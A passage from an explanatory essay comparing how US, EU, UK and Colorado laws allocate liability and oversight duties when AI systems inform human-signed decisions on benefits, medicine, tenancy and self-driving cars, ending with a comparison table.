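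The law has large exceptions. It excludes activities involving technology for fraud prevention, so the cleaner's fraud flag might fall outside it even though benefit decisions are generally covered. Hospitals and health insurers covered by the federal health privacy law are exempt from most of the notice and review duties, except in employment decisions. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) adds that the new law dropped the impact assessments its 2024 predecessor required. Those assessments would have made organisations examine a model before it harmed anyone.

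### Clinical software that a doctor can check

In American medical device law, a doctor's ability to check a recommendation can exempt the software from regulation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software for doctors from the definition of a medical device, so its maker doesn't need the approval of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from tests and monitoring equipment.
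2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional by giving recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she need not rely primarily on the software.

Software that suggests a drug and shows the guideline and patient data behind the suggestion could meet all four. The tools for detecting brain bleeds in the mock-juror experiments could not, because they analyse images, so they are medical devices no matter how carefully a radiologist checks their results.

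The fourth condition roughly separates recommendations that a doctor can compare with a published guideline from bare probabilities, which she can do little to check. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA also concluded that software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify, because the doctor has too little time to review the basis for a recommendation and is more prone to automation bias.

The agency relaxed one requirement of this guidance in January 2026. It had previously said that software should offer a list of options, not one specific answer. It now says it won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This means makers don't have to add poor options just to produce a list, but it relies more heavily on the doctor to notice when the single recommendation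 is wrong.

The exemption from FDA examination depends on what the maker intends the software to do, not on how a hospital uses it, so the software can remain exempt even if a hospital gives its doctors two minutes per patient and nobody opens the guideline. The mammogram experiment is a reason for concern, because software can avoid the examination merely because a doctor could review its output. The doctor remains liable for malpractice as usual.

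### Duties to support the reviewer

The EU's AI Act requires other people to equip the reviewer. It sets special duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits. A maker can sometimes avoid the high-risk category by showing that its system only does preparatory work for a human, but not if the system profiles people, as the fraud model does. The caseworker's sign-off therefore wouldn't exempt the model from the Act's special duties.

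Article 14 requires developers, which the Act calls providers, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Depending on the risk, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. A developer can build some oversight measures into the system and leave others for the deployer to carry out.

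Article 26 requires deployers to follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If deployers control the input data, they must ensure it is relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. They must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the developer and the authorities and suspend its use.

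In the benefits office, the developer would have to show the caseworker why a claim scored high and give her a way to reject the flag. The office would have to train her and give her the authority to reject it. A manager who knew about the late payroll records would have trouble explaining why the office kept running the model on incomplete data. Neither article mentions quotas or thresholds, though "support" could reasonably include enough time to read a file. The duty on automation bias may achieve little by itself, since the warning in the Joint Research Centre's experiment made no difference.

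These duties don't apply yet, because EU bodies agreed in May 2026 to delay them. They start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. In an opinion column, *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody says exactly how companies should meet or enforce the requirement for a competent person with authority. Companies will have to settle some of this in practice. If they fail to meet the duties, authorities can fine the developer or the deployer, but Articles 14 and 26 don't give the cleaner compensation.

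### Who has to pay

Article 82 of the GDPR lets people claim compensation for harm caused by a breach of the regulation. If the caseworker's review was only a token one and no exception applied, the office broke Article 22, and the cleaner could claim her losses from the office. If the review was genuine, she would have to rely on something else, such as inaccurate data, negligence or a benefits appeal. She would claim against the organisation that decided how to use her data, so the caseworker normally wouldn't pay. Contracts can also create liability, as the plaintiffs in the nH Predict litigation argue, and lawyers and doctors can also face professional sanctions.

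Colorado's law divides the cost between developers and deployers, whose "relative fault" the court must decide. This rule applies only to lawsuits that allege unlawful discrimination under state law, where an automated system materially influenced the decision. Suppose a landlord rejects a tenant because of a screening score, and a court finds discrimination and awards $100,000. If the developer trained the model on biased data and the landlord chose an extreme threshold, the court might put 40 per cent of the fault on the developer and 60 per cent on the landlord.

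To reach those percentages, the court has to examine choices made before the sign-off, which would get less attention if it looked only at who signed. But the tenant may not collect the whole sum, because the law doesn't create joint liability beyond what existing law allows. If each party owes only its share and the landlord is bankrupt, she gets $40,000. Nguyen and colleagues note that companies can usually decide by contract who will bear the cost of an AI system's failure. Colorado restricts this by voiding terms that would make one company cover another's liability for the other's own discriminatory acts. Without that restriction, a large developer could push the whole cost onto a small landlord.

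A developer is liable under the rule only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. An employer that buys software for scheduling shifts and uses it to decide whom to dismiss can't expect the developer to share liability. The rule doesn't assign any fault to the individual reviewer, but it doesn't protect her from liability under other laws.

The rule probably wouldn't help the cleaner. She would have to show that the fraud model discriminated unlawfully, for example because its errors fell more heavily on people of one ethnic group. A late payroll record that could affect anyone isn't discrimination. The law gives people no new right to sue over the notice and review duties, which only the state's attorney general can enforce. Until 2030, if a violation can be fixed, the attorney general must usually give the organisation 60 days to fix it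 before taking action.

### Immunity for the person in the driving seat

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person nearest to the machine more directly than any of the laws above. It creates a scheme for authorising cars that can drive themselves safely and legally. While an authorised system is driving, the person in the driving seat, the "user-in-charge", is generally not criminally liable for how the car drives. If the car runs a red light, the regulator can fine the company responsible for the system or suspend the authorisation. The Act also makes it a crime for companies to mislead the regulator about safety.

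The immunity has limits. The car may issue a transition demand, a warning that gives the user a set time to take over, and she becomes responsible for the driving when that time runs out. She also keeps duties unrelated to steering, such as having insurance. The immunity covers criminal offences, not compensation. Under an earlier Act of 2018, the car's insurer pays people injured while the car is driving itself and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, so an injured pedestrian doesn't have to find out whether the sensor or the software failed.

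Drivers get this protection only if nobody has to watch the road. Under the Act, a car travels autonomously only when no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The systems in the Tempe crash and *Benavides v. Tesla* both depended on a driver watching the road, so neither driver would have qualified. The Act therefore does not protect people who do the job Vasquez had. It encourages companies to build cars that don't need a person to monitor them, and makes the companies responsible for how those cars drive.

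A similar law for benefits would let an approved model stop payments without a caseworker and make the office responsible for every mistake, so it would at least be clear who was responsible. But when a car hands back control, a driver can look at the road, whereas in such an office it might be that nobody ever looks at the cleaner's file. The British scheme is also untested, since the government aims to bring it fully into force only in the second half of 2027.

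### When the software is a defective product

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put a new Product Liability Directive into national law. It makes clear that software, including AI, is a product, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. The injured person has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. But a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person shows that the defect or link is likely.

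Under the directive, the manufacturer of a defective product owes the injured person full compensation even if a third party helped to cause the harm. If defective software misses a brain bleed and the radiologist misses it too, the manufacturer cannot reduce the patient's claim by arguing that the radiologist should have caught the error. It may be able to recover part of the compensation from the hospital under national law.

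The directive does much less for people who lose money because of an office decision. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so the cleaner could not use it to recover her income support. An organisation doesn't become a manufacturer merely by using software, though it can become one by substantially modifying the product. Choosing a threshold that the developer's instructions allow probably isn't a substantial modification, so a patient harmed by a hospital's badly chosen threshold would need to sue the hospital for negligence.

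The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have made it easier for people suing over someone's fault to obtain evidence about high-risk AI, and would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that the fault caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and later did so. Claims based on fault therefore still depend on national law.

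The proposal might not have helped the cleaner much, because its preamble excluded harm from a human assessment in which the AI had only provided information or advice. The Commission reasoned that in such cases people could trace the harm to the human who acted. An office could have argued that the caseworker assessed the flag, so the new rules didn't apply. A signature could then have removed the claimant's extra help with proof, repeating the problem that critics find in Article 22.

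### Which choices each law covers

The table shows which upstream choices each law covers and what remains for the signer. A "yes" means the law can affect the choice, not that it would prevent a bad one. Other laws, such as employment law and professional rules, may add to the signer's duties.

| Law | Model | Data | Threshold | Workflow | Override rules | What it leaves on the signer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
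| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | Yes, if others draw strongly on its score | Yes, if the article applies | Only if crossing it settles the case | Yes, in judging whether the review is real | Yes, the reviewer must be able to change the result | No liability under the article, but her review can decide whether it applies |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Indirectly, through the role of profiling | Yes, for sensitive data | No | Yes, in judging whether the review is real | Yes, on the ICO's draft reading | No liability under this test, but her review can decide whether the safeguards apply |
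| US exemption for clinical software | Yes, the doctor must be able to review its basis | Yes, image analysis doesn't qualify | No | Only whether the software is for urgent decisions | No | Checking the recommendation, with the usual liability for malpractice |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes, people must be able to oversee it | Yes, input data the deployer controls | Not by name | Yes, through training and support | Yes | Carrying out the oversight her employer assigns |
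| Colorado's 2026 law | Yes, through developers' documentation and in discrimination claims | Yes, through the right to correct it and in discrimination claims | Only in discrimination claims | Yes, in reviews after an adverse decision | Yes, in reviews after an adverse decision | No share under the fault rule, but no immunity under other laws |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Yes, the car must be safe enough to authorise | As part of the car's safety | As part of the car's safety | Yes, through the handover to the user | Yes, through transition demands | Taking over in time, and duties such as insurance |
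| EU Product Liability Directive | Yes, if it is defective | Yes, if it makes the product defective | Only if the manufacturer's setting is defective | Only the product's own design and instructions | Only those built into the product | Any negligence under national law, which doesn't reduce the manufacturer's debt to the victim |
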